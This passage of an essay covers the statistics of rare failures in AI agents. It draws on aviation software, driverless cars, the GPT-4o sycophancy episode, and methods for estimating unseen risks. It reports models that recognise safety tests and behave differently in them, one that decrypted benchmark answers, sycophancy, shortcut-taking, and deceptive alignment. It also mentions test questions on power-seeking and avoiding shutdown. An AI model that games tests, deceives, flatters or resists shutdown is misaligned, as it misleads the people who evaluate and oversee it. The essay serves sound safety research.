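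| 1.5 billion | almost zero | 1 in 500 million | 0.02 |

The developers' 10,000 tests will almost certainly miss the fault, and even if every test passes, the agent could still cause 3,000 disasters a month. The developers would need 30 million clean tests to show that the disaster rate is no higher than 1 in 10 million, and at that rate the agent should still ask before acting. Acting without asking is better only if the rate is below 1 in 500 million, because the expected loss is then less than the $0.10 cost of asking. Showing that the rate is that low would take 1.5 billion clean tests.

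### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers ran into this problem when computers took over critical jobs in aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that their work on it began with requirements for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. Their original paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), cites a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting that requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

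In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test the claim that a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. If the claim is true, a single copy would run for 1.1 million years on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

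Finding and fixing faults doesn't shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed its first few bugs, and assumed it would keep improving at the same pace. To reach the aviation standard, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

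Having three teams write separate versions of a program and taking a majority vote doesn't avoid the problem either. The calculation again depends on independent failures, and according to Butler and Finelli, nobody can test for independence at this level. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could run the system for 100 years and would probably never see a joint failure, so they might conclude that the versions were independent and the system was hundreds of times safer than it is. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than independence would predict.

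The office agent's developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run many tests at once. If a simulated task takes a minute, 1,000 copies of the agent could finish 30 million tests in three weeks. Butler and Finelli note that a system which receives inputs rarely but processes them quickly could be tested to the aviation standard within weeks, but they warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. The developers of an AI agent may be able to run enough tests, but they would depend heavily on the simulation being realistic and the checking being right.

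Littlewood and Strigini concluded that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and an observer knows nothing else about it, the observer should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing. They also report that in some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years. A single user could safely ignore such a fault, but if a million copies were running, it would cause an error about every two days.

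*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applied the rule of three to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. To show that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would probably have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years.

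Waymo has almost reached the smaller figure, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But its cars drove most of those miles as commercial taxis, which supports Kalra and Paddock's view that a company cannot collect enough miles before release. Waymo still doesn't report deaths as a separate category because it says it has driven too few miles to detect a statistically significant difference.

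### Tests that leave out the dangerous situation

The rule of three treats tests as a random sample of real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on the setting in which it is used. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert a reliability figure measured in one setting into a figure for another.

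Suppose the office agent destroys records only while a company is moving its archive to a new server. One task in 100,000 takes place during a move, and one in 100 of those goes wrong, which gives the overall rate of 1 in 10 million. Even a billion tests will not reveal the fault if the test environment never includes a move. With 300 tests run during moves, the developers would have a 95% chance of finding it, the same chance as with 30 million tests on tasks chosen at random from real use. But they would run those 300 tests only if they already suspected that moves were dangerous.

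A test set can also be smaller than it looks. Developers often produce thousands of tests by changing the names and amounts in a few basic tasks. If 10,000 tests come from 50 basic tasks, and the result depends only on the basic task, the developers have in effect run 50 tests. They can claim only that the failure rate is below about 6%.

### Failures that count as passes

Testers also have to notice failures. If they check only whether the office agent paid an invoice, a run in which it paid the invoice and deleted the tax records will count as a pass. If their checks catch half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 6/n. The tests set no limit on the rate of any kind of failure that the checks never catch.

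Records from real use can have the same gap. Waymo's safety statistics count crashes, so a stopped car appears in them only if another vehicle hits it. They do not count the long stops or the delayed ambulance during the San Francisco power cut as failures.

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that had passed its tests but was sycophantic. It flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

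OpenAI checked the model in several ways before such a release. Automated evaluations scored it on mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Experts spent time talking to it, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations covered mainly what a malicious user could do with the model, but also its answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions by measures such as thumbs-up ratings and how much people use them.

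The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. But no check required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published rules for its models explicitly discourage such behaviour. The company was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made that research part of the release process.

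The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. Some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether these subjective impressions justified holding back an update with good results. It released the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

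The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together made the model sycophantic. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI had already admitted in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The A/B test used the same kind of feedback, so both training and the test favored answers that users liked. A flattering model would do well at both, so a larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in its mistake.

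The episode was not a black swan, because people inside the company knew of the danger and the failure was common enough to show up within a few days of normal use. That makes it more worrying that the checks missed it, since a rare failure would have been harder to find. OpenAI also observed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, so its tests had fallen behind the way people used the product.

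Some of OpenAI's fixes were specific to the incident, such as adding a test for sycophancy. Others were more general, such as promising to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the measurements looked good and the only evidence was a tester's impression. That could help with a failure nobody has written a test for, if a tester senses it and someone acts on the warning.

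### Models that recognise a test

Many AI models can tell a safety test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) write in *EvalDetectBench* that the most advanced language models can often recognise tests, and that this undermines test results if the models behave differently in real use.

A model can internally distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from real ones. The classifier scored above 0.7 for every model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This indicates that the models contain the information, but not that they act on it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness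 to nearly the American level in a few months.

Evaluators have sometimes refused to rely on their own results because the model recognised that it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on an advanced model because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a similar decision by Anthropic, which withheld the full results of a set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for crimes, because the model had clearly recognised the scenarios. The tests were also mostly variations on three basic scenarios, so they would have provided limited evidence even if the model had not recognised them.

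Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking, which helped it cheat by decrypting the answers.

It is less clear how much a model's awareness of being tested usually changes its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that this awareness had shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

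A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and, in some runs, added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. These figures come from a single task and a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

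Models can behave worse in safety tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the results substantially in opposite directions. Hsu and Arnesen suggest that the models' guesses about a test's purpose may explain the gap.

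There is good evidence that models recognise tests, but the effect on their behaviour varies in size and direction. The danger for developers who rely on clean tests is that a model may be more careful when it suspects a test. Suppose the office agent recognises 99% of its tests and, during them, always asks before acting. Only 300,000 of its 30 million clean tests would then show how it normally behaves, and the upper limit on its failure rate would rise from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000. If the developers didn't know how many tests it had recognised, they couldn't calculate a limit.

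### Updates, new tools and other agents

Test results describe the version that the developers tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that trying to fix one fault can introduce another, and that the resulting loss of reliability is "unbounded". They think developers can regain confidence only by running the changed program for a long time without a failure. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. If the office agent's developers updated it every month and wanted 30 million tests without a failure each time, they would have to run three test tasks for every real one.

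Companies usually base some of their confidence in a new version on how earlier versions performed. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many software releases, and the company says that splitting them by release would leave too few miles for useful statistics. It evaluates each new release separately before putting it on the road. Combining the miles is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect on safety, but a dangerous fault introduced in the latest release would barely show in the total.

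Giving an agent a new tool can affect its safety more than updating its software. Suppose the developers test the office agent when it can move files but not delete them permanently, and a customer later connects it to a backup system that lets it do both. The agent's software hasn't changed, and clearing out old files was harmless in every test, but now doing so can destroy the only remaining copy.

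Agents can also cause a failure together that none of them would cause alone. For example, two office agents might each have the job of deleting duplicate files. One finds the same records in folders A and B and deletes the copy in A. At the same moment, the other deletes the copy in B, and the records are lost. Both agents followed a sensible rule, and each would have passed any number of tests in which it worked alone. The chance of such a clash rises faster than the number of agents, because the number of possible pairs does. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 100 agents form 4,950.

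### What clean tests do establish

Testing is still useful for finding more frequent faults. If the office agent destroyed the records once in 1,000 tasks, 10,000 realistic tests would have a 99.995% chance of revealing it. A fault that frequent would cause 10,000 disasters a month, so ruling it out is worthwhile. A single destroyed archive during testing would also prove that the fault exists, whereas a passed test doesn't prove that the agent is safe.

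Enough driving can show how safe driverless cars are in ordinary conditions. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, a fleet needs to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it injures people no more often than human drivers do, and 100 cars could cover that distance in two months. Real fleets do injure people, so they need more miles, but Waymo's cars have driven far more than that. Waymo estimates that they have had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Both differences are statistically significant. These results give passengers good reason to trust the cars on an ordinary day, but they don't show what would happen in an earthquake.

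Some engineers think the pessimism about measuring software reliability went too far. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that developers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. Butler and Finelli would partly agree, since they object to quantifying extreme reliability but accept that tests can measure moderate levels.

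Developers normally have some beliefs about a system's reliability before they test it, and Littlewood and Strigini's formula can include them. In its simplest form, the prior belief is equivalent to a number of hours without a failure, which is added to the hours of failure-free testing. An observer whose prior belief is worth 1,000,000 hours, and who then sees 1,000 hours without a failure, should give even odds that the next 1,001,000 hours will be free of failures. After the same tests, an observer with no prior belief would give even odds for only 1,000 hours. The same tests can therefore support very different conclusions, and nearly all of the first observer's confidence comes from what they believed before testing.

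An observer who is optimistic about a system's safety may be right, but needs scientific grounds for such a strong belief. For many physical products, engineers can get these grounds by testing under extreme conditions, because a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this reasoning doesn't work for software, which tends to fail on particular combinations of events rather than under too great a load. An AI agent that handles a hard task correctly may still fail on an easier one.

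A developer's good record also gives only limited confidence that its next system will be safe enough. If a method has produced a safe enough system n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes, that leaves a 10% chance that the ninth system will not be safe enough. They consider even this optimistic, because the next system may differ from the previous ones in some way that matters.

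Prior beliefs can also become less favourable as a developer learns more. In its safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

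## Estimating the probability of failures too rare to observe

If developers count only passes and failures, n tests without a failure can't support a claimed failure rate below about 3/n. But testers can also record what kind of failure occurred, how likely the system was to fail on a given task, or what happened inside the model. Several statistical methods use this information to estimate the probability of failures that nobody has seen, or that are too rare to count.

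### Good–Turing estimation

Suppose the office agent's developers run 10,000 tests and sort the results into kinds. Most are "no failure". Among the failures, some kinds turn up many times, such as paying an invoice twice, and 12 kinds turn up exactly once. Good–Turing estimation divides the number of kinds seen once by the number of tests:

12 / 10,000 = 0.12%

The missing mass is the total probability of all kinds of event not yet observed. The estimate here is about 0.12%, so the next test has about that chance of showing a new kind of failure. If users give the agent 10 million tasks a month, about 12,000 of them will fail in ways that the tests never showed.

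This works because exactly 12 of the 10,000 tests gave a kind of result that none of the other 9,999 gave, so a test picked at random from the 10,000 has a 12 in 10,000 chance of being one of them. The next test will be compared with 10,000 earlier results instead of 9,999, which makes little difference, so it should show something new about as often. Alan Turing devised the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

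*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee, due to McAllester and Ortiz, for the method's accuracy. With N tests, there is at least a 95% chance that the estimate differs from the true missing mass by no more than:

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / N)

For 10,000 tests, the guaranteed margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the developers can be sure only that the true rate is below about 5.2%. The guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution, and the actual error is usually much smaller, since a count of 12 typically varies by three or four. But guaranteeing accuracy to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 26 million tests.

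The estimate also depends on how finely the testers sort failures into kinds. If they grouped the 12 single failures together as "sent something to the wrong person", no kind would have been seen exactly once, and the estimate would fall to zero. If they treated every failure as its own kind, the estimate would equal the overall failure rate.

When all 10,000 tests pass, there are no failures to sort and the estimate is again zero, which is too optimistic. Software testers avoid this by sorting successful runs as well. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compares testing a program to surveying the insects of a rain forest. Each input from a fuzzer, a tool that generates test inputs automatically, corresponds to a captured insect, and the input's path through the program corresponds to the insect's species. An input that exposed a new vulnerability would count as a new species, so the chance that the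 next input exposes one can't exceed the chance that it belongs to a new species.

Böhme tried this on six security-critical programs, running a popular fuzzer called AFL for a total of 8.2 months. What AFL tries next depends on what it has already found, so its inputs aren't chosen independently at random. The estimates still became more accurate as the number of inputs grew.

The office agent's developers could sort its clean runs by which tools it used and in what order. If 40 of the 10,000 runs each followed a sequence that no other run did, about 0.4% of real tasks would follow a sequence that nobody had tested. Most of those tasks would probably go well, but the developers would know how much of the agent's work their tests had not covered. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends this reasoning to situations that a machine-learning system has encountered, but too few times for its developers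 to rely on it there.

The method assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. If the test environment never includes a move to a new server, the missing mass doesn't include failures caused by such a move. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) sets a similar condition for security tests. Their estimates hold for an attacker who has no more resources than the tester and no better fuzzer. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) compares Good–Turing with newer estimators designed to reduce its bias or average error, but no estimator can make up for tests that leave out part of real use.

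### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a query that has produced 1,000 safe answers may still produce a dangerous one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a particular behaviour. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger deployment.

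The developer first draws a few hundred queries from the same source as the real ones and measures the elicitation probability p of each. The developer then converts each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line for the highest scores from many kinds of distribution. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

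Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −log p for the worst query by a constant factor, which is 0.75 in the invented example below.

| Number of queries | −log₁₀ p for the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
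| 1 million (forecast) | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. They mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, because they could calculate this without sampling any answers.

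The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

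*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* also covers misaligned actions, which go against the developers' intentions. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions. Some answers involved seeking power, avoiding being switched off or copying its own weights elsewhere. They used small tests, in which no instructions made the model favour the bad answer, to forecast how often this would happen in a larger set. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. But the questions were few and artificial, and a model's choice between two written options may differ from what it would do as an agent.

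Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk over many queries can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous.

The forecasts covered up to three orders of magnitude more queries than the test, for example 90,000 queries from a test of 100. The researchers think the trend could extend to real deployments, but to check this they would have had to generate millions or billions of queries.

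The office agent's 10 million monthly tasks are 1,000 times its 10,000 tests, which is just within the tested range. But suppose again that it destroys records only during archive moves, which are one task in 100,000. There is a 90% chance that 10,000 random tests include no move. The ten highest elicitation probabilities would then come from other tasks, and a line fitted to them would give no information about moves. The method assumes that the worst queries in use are more extreme versions of the worst queries in the test. It also assumes that both sets come from the same source, which may not hold if attackers change their queries after seeing the model's responses.

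### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe version

Measuring elicitation probabilities by sampling can require a large number of answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. For each request, they first took one answer, built by choosing the most likely next word at every step, and then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

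| Model | Requests with a harmful first answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and its errors matter more as the number of samples grows. With 10,000 samples per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would make 63% of safe requests look dangerous. Olmo's low figure suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least for Olmo's answers.

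Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples with importance sampling, a long-established technique for estimating rare events. They make the rare event common by sampling from a different model, and then correct for having done so. To build the unsafe model, they compare the original's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and add the difference while it answers. This is called activation steering. The judge then marks the harmful answers, and each one counts according to how much less likely it was in the original model:

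estimated probability = (1/k) × sum over harmful answers of [probability in the original / probability in the unsafe version]

Suppose we sample k = 500 answers from the unsafe version of the model, and only one possible answer is harmful. The original model gives that answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the unsafe version with a probability of 1 in 5. About 100 of the 500 samples will be the harmful answer, and each counts as 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. If we sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none of them was harmful.

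If the two models are too different, a few answers can receive huge weights and make the estimate erratic. Angell and colleagues limit this by mixing the unsafe model with the original, or by switching to the original after the first part of an answer. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the best settings. With this method, they could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination.

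The accuracy check compared the estimates with 10,000 direct samples per request and excluded requests for which none of those samples was harmful. It is therefore good evidence that the estimates are accurate for rates down to about 1 in 10,000. Some estimates are far lower, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, and 10,000 samples can't confirm rates that small.

A low failure rate for one request may mean little, because rewording the request can change the rate enormously. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about 1 in a million of answering harmfully. For one paraphrase the chance was 19%, so a developer who tested only the original wording would have underestimated the danger by a factor of about 200,000. Angell and colleagues also combined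 importance sampling with extreme-value reasoning, using estimates from 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were good, but both sets of paraphrases came from the same model and the same requests.

In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blend the original model with an unsafe version in varying proportions, measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and extrapolate to the unblended original. This works because the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly as the original's share grows. On the small model Qwen 3 4B, the method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling and did better than importance sampling. However, this comparison measured how well each method separated requests that would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts from those that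 would not, which is easier than estimating the rate itself.

Both approaches can fail if the unsafe version misbehaves in different ways from the original. A reader's comment on Pernice and Aranguri's article gives an example. Suppose the original calls a user a "numbskull" once in a million conversations and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the unsafe version says "numbskull" often and "buffoon" almost never. The blends would reveal only "numbskull", and the extrapolated rate of insults would be about ten times too low. Similarly, an unsafe version of the office agent that readily leaked passwords might never delete an archive.

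### Estimating from a model's internals

Importance sampling still needs examples of the failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares it with methods that don't. Wu and Hilton call the problem low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's output will have some property, given the model and a precise description of its inputs, even when random sampling would never show that property.

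The researchers used language models with one, two and four layers, tiny by current standards. For each of eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code, they chose 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model rarely produced next. They measured the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, by running each model about 4.3 billion times. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

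Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that would make the model produce the chosen token and weighting each one by how often it would occur naturally. The other two used activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to numbers inside the model and estimates the rare event's probability from the distribution's tail. The simpler of these fits a bell curve to how far the chosen token's score is below the highest score.

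The more sophisticated version, quadratic logit decomposition, starts from the list of numbers the model computes just before choosing a token. It splits each list into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real examples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token even if no real example did. The method assumes the two parts are independent, so that any first part could occur with any second part.

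Importance sampling did best, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. The bell curve was barely better than guessing the same number every time. But the scoring rule couldn't handle estimates of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real application. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate.

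Parulekar and Liu also tried a new method that approaches the rare event in stages. It starts with typical internal states of the model, keeps those closest to producing the chosen token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If each stage keeps one state in ten, nine stages reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on two of the three models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the third. Quadratic logit decomposition did better when they penalised underestimates much more. A developer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate its probability.

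The Alignment Research Center pursues methods of this kind because finding a dangerous input can be much harder than estimating how common such inputs are. Wu and Hilton give the example of SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into a 256-digit binary number. It is infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the function as random lets us estimate that output's probability at 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

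The Alignment Research Center is especially concerned about deceptive alignment, its term for a model that behaves well in tests while waiting for a chance to do harm. Such a model might almost never mistake a test for real use, so testers would find no input that makes it misbehave. The organisation's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that the model would still have a small probability of making that mistake, far higher than a harmless model's probability of causing a catastrophe by accident. Even a very inaccurate estimate could therefore distinguish the two. Developers might also train a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe, without having to cause a catastrophe first.

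The same article gives the example of a disaster that requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active 1% of the time and they are treated as independent, the estimated probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. As with safeguards that share a cause of failure, this estimate is far too low if one unusual input can activate all 20 together. The Alignment Research Center's programme depends on finding such dependencies inside the model, so that it assumes independence only where that is justified.

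The most recent results are promising but concern much simpler systems. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the behaviour of small neural networks without running any inputs. They describe the distribution of inputs by a few statistics, such as averages and correlations, and calculate how each layer changes these. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, they estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with an error below 30%. But these networks had random weights. An AI agent's behaviour comes almost entirely from training, which gives a network structure that these calculations don't yet account for.

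### Automated search for rare failures

Developers can also use AI models to look for failures. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for categories of ordinary query that lead a model to break a rule. One AI model proposes a category, another writes queries in it, and a third scores the tested model's answers. The search then concentrates on the categories with the worst scores. Across seven models and 12 rules, such as not encouraging illegal behaviour, this method found violations with fewer queries than trying categories at random. For example, one model was much more likely to predict that AI would rule humanity if the user asked in Chinese about future technology and wanted a list.

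Goodfire's *model diff amplification* exaggerates the difference between a model before and after a stage of training, so that a rare harmful side effect of the training may show up often. The newest search results concern AI agents. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a system that ran agents in 347 automatically generated environments, collected 1,244 failures with explanations, and used them to produce 536 descriptions of what went wrong. Of the 961 failures used in a comparison, 264 fell under "incomplete" in a standard list of eight categories. The new system divided those 264 among 163 groups, so a developer who looked only at the standard category would have missed most of the variety.

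Finding a failure shows that it can happen, but not how often it will happen in real use. Suppose a search reveals that the office agent destroys records in one of every 100 archive moves. If one task in 100,000 involves a move, the agent destroys records this way in 1 in 10 million tasks. If one task in 100 does, the rate is 1 in 10,000. The developers need data on real use to tell which rate applies. Even then, they have only a minimum for the overall rate of record destruction, because the agent may also destroy records in ways that the search missed.

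*ProbeAgent*'s system searched for failures rather than sampling ordinary work, so the 1,244 it found don't imply a failure rate, and Good–Turing estimation wouldn't apply to them directly. An unsuccessful search is also hard to interpret. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to matter and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

A search for dangerous inputs can lead to an estimate if someone can calculate how likely each input is in real use. Wu and Hilton note that any search method then becomes a form of importance sampling. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has developed a related calculation called the propensity bound, which gives a minimum for how often a behaviour occurs. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about this work, explains that the bound also helps the search. An AI system learning to find a very rare behaviour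 gets almost no feedback, because nearly every attempt fails equally. The bound is a smoother measure that can show which attempts came closer. In one case, the search found that a Qwen model would advise a depressed user to injure themselves.

### Failures that nobody can name

Most of these methods require someone to specify the failure in advance, or at least to recognise it. Jones and colleagues had to choose a harmful sentence or a bad answer, and Wu and Hilton had to choose a token. Angell and colleagues relied on a judge, and they acknowledge that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm that a judge would not detect. If the office agent's developers asked a judge to look for angry emails and wrong payments, they could estimate the rates of both precisely without learning how often two agents delete each other's copies of a file.

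The Alignment Research Center's approach requires a "catastrophe detector", a program that recognises any action leading to large-scale harm. The organisation says it doesn't know how to build one. It hopes an imperfect detector would be enough, because the approach aims to estimate probabilities as small as one in a trillion, and even a system skilled at hiding its actions might be caught that often. But this helps only if the detector has some chance of recognising the harm, which its designers may not have anticipated.

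Good–Turing estimation doesn't require a list of failures in advance, which makes it the most relevant of these methods to unknown unknowns. Testers still have to notice when something new happens, and the tests have to resemble real use. The estimate also combines trivial and terrible surprises in a single figure. If nobody had yet seen the office agent destroy records, that disaster would make up about one part in 12,000 of the 0.12% missing mass, and the estimate would be almost the same without it.

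## How a black swan becomes a merely rare event

Until someone describes a disaster, developers can only estimate its probability together with that of every other surprise. Once it has been described, developers can search old records for it, measure what leads to it and write tests for it. The disaster is as dangerous as before, but it is now a rare event that people can plan for. Economists and philosophers use the term "awareness growth" for the first step, in which a new possibility is added to the event space.

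### From unnamed to measured

Suppose the office agent's disasters come from the clash described earlier, in which two agents each delete the copy of a file that the other was relying on. Until someone thinks of this, the developers still need the 30 million clean tests, and those tests must happen to include pairs of agents. Then a customer loses a folder of old newsletters, and an engineer works out why by comparing the two agents' logs.

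The developers can now count something. They search the logs of 2 million tasks and find 400 occasions when two agents were checking the same file at the same moment, or one in every 5,000 tasks. They then create 1,000 such occasions on purpose, using worthless files, and 20 of them (2%) end with the last copy gone. The chance that a task destroys a file in this way is therefore:

1/5,000 × 1/50 = 1/250,000

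If one lost file in 40 belongs to records that nobody can restore, the disaster happens once in 10 million tasks. The developers have found the right figure with 1,000 tests instead of 30 million, and without seeing a disaster. Chance affects the result, but with 20 losses in 1,000 trials, the true share of trials that end in a loss is probably between 1.2% and 3.1%.

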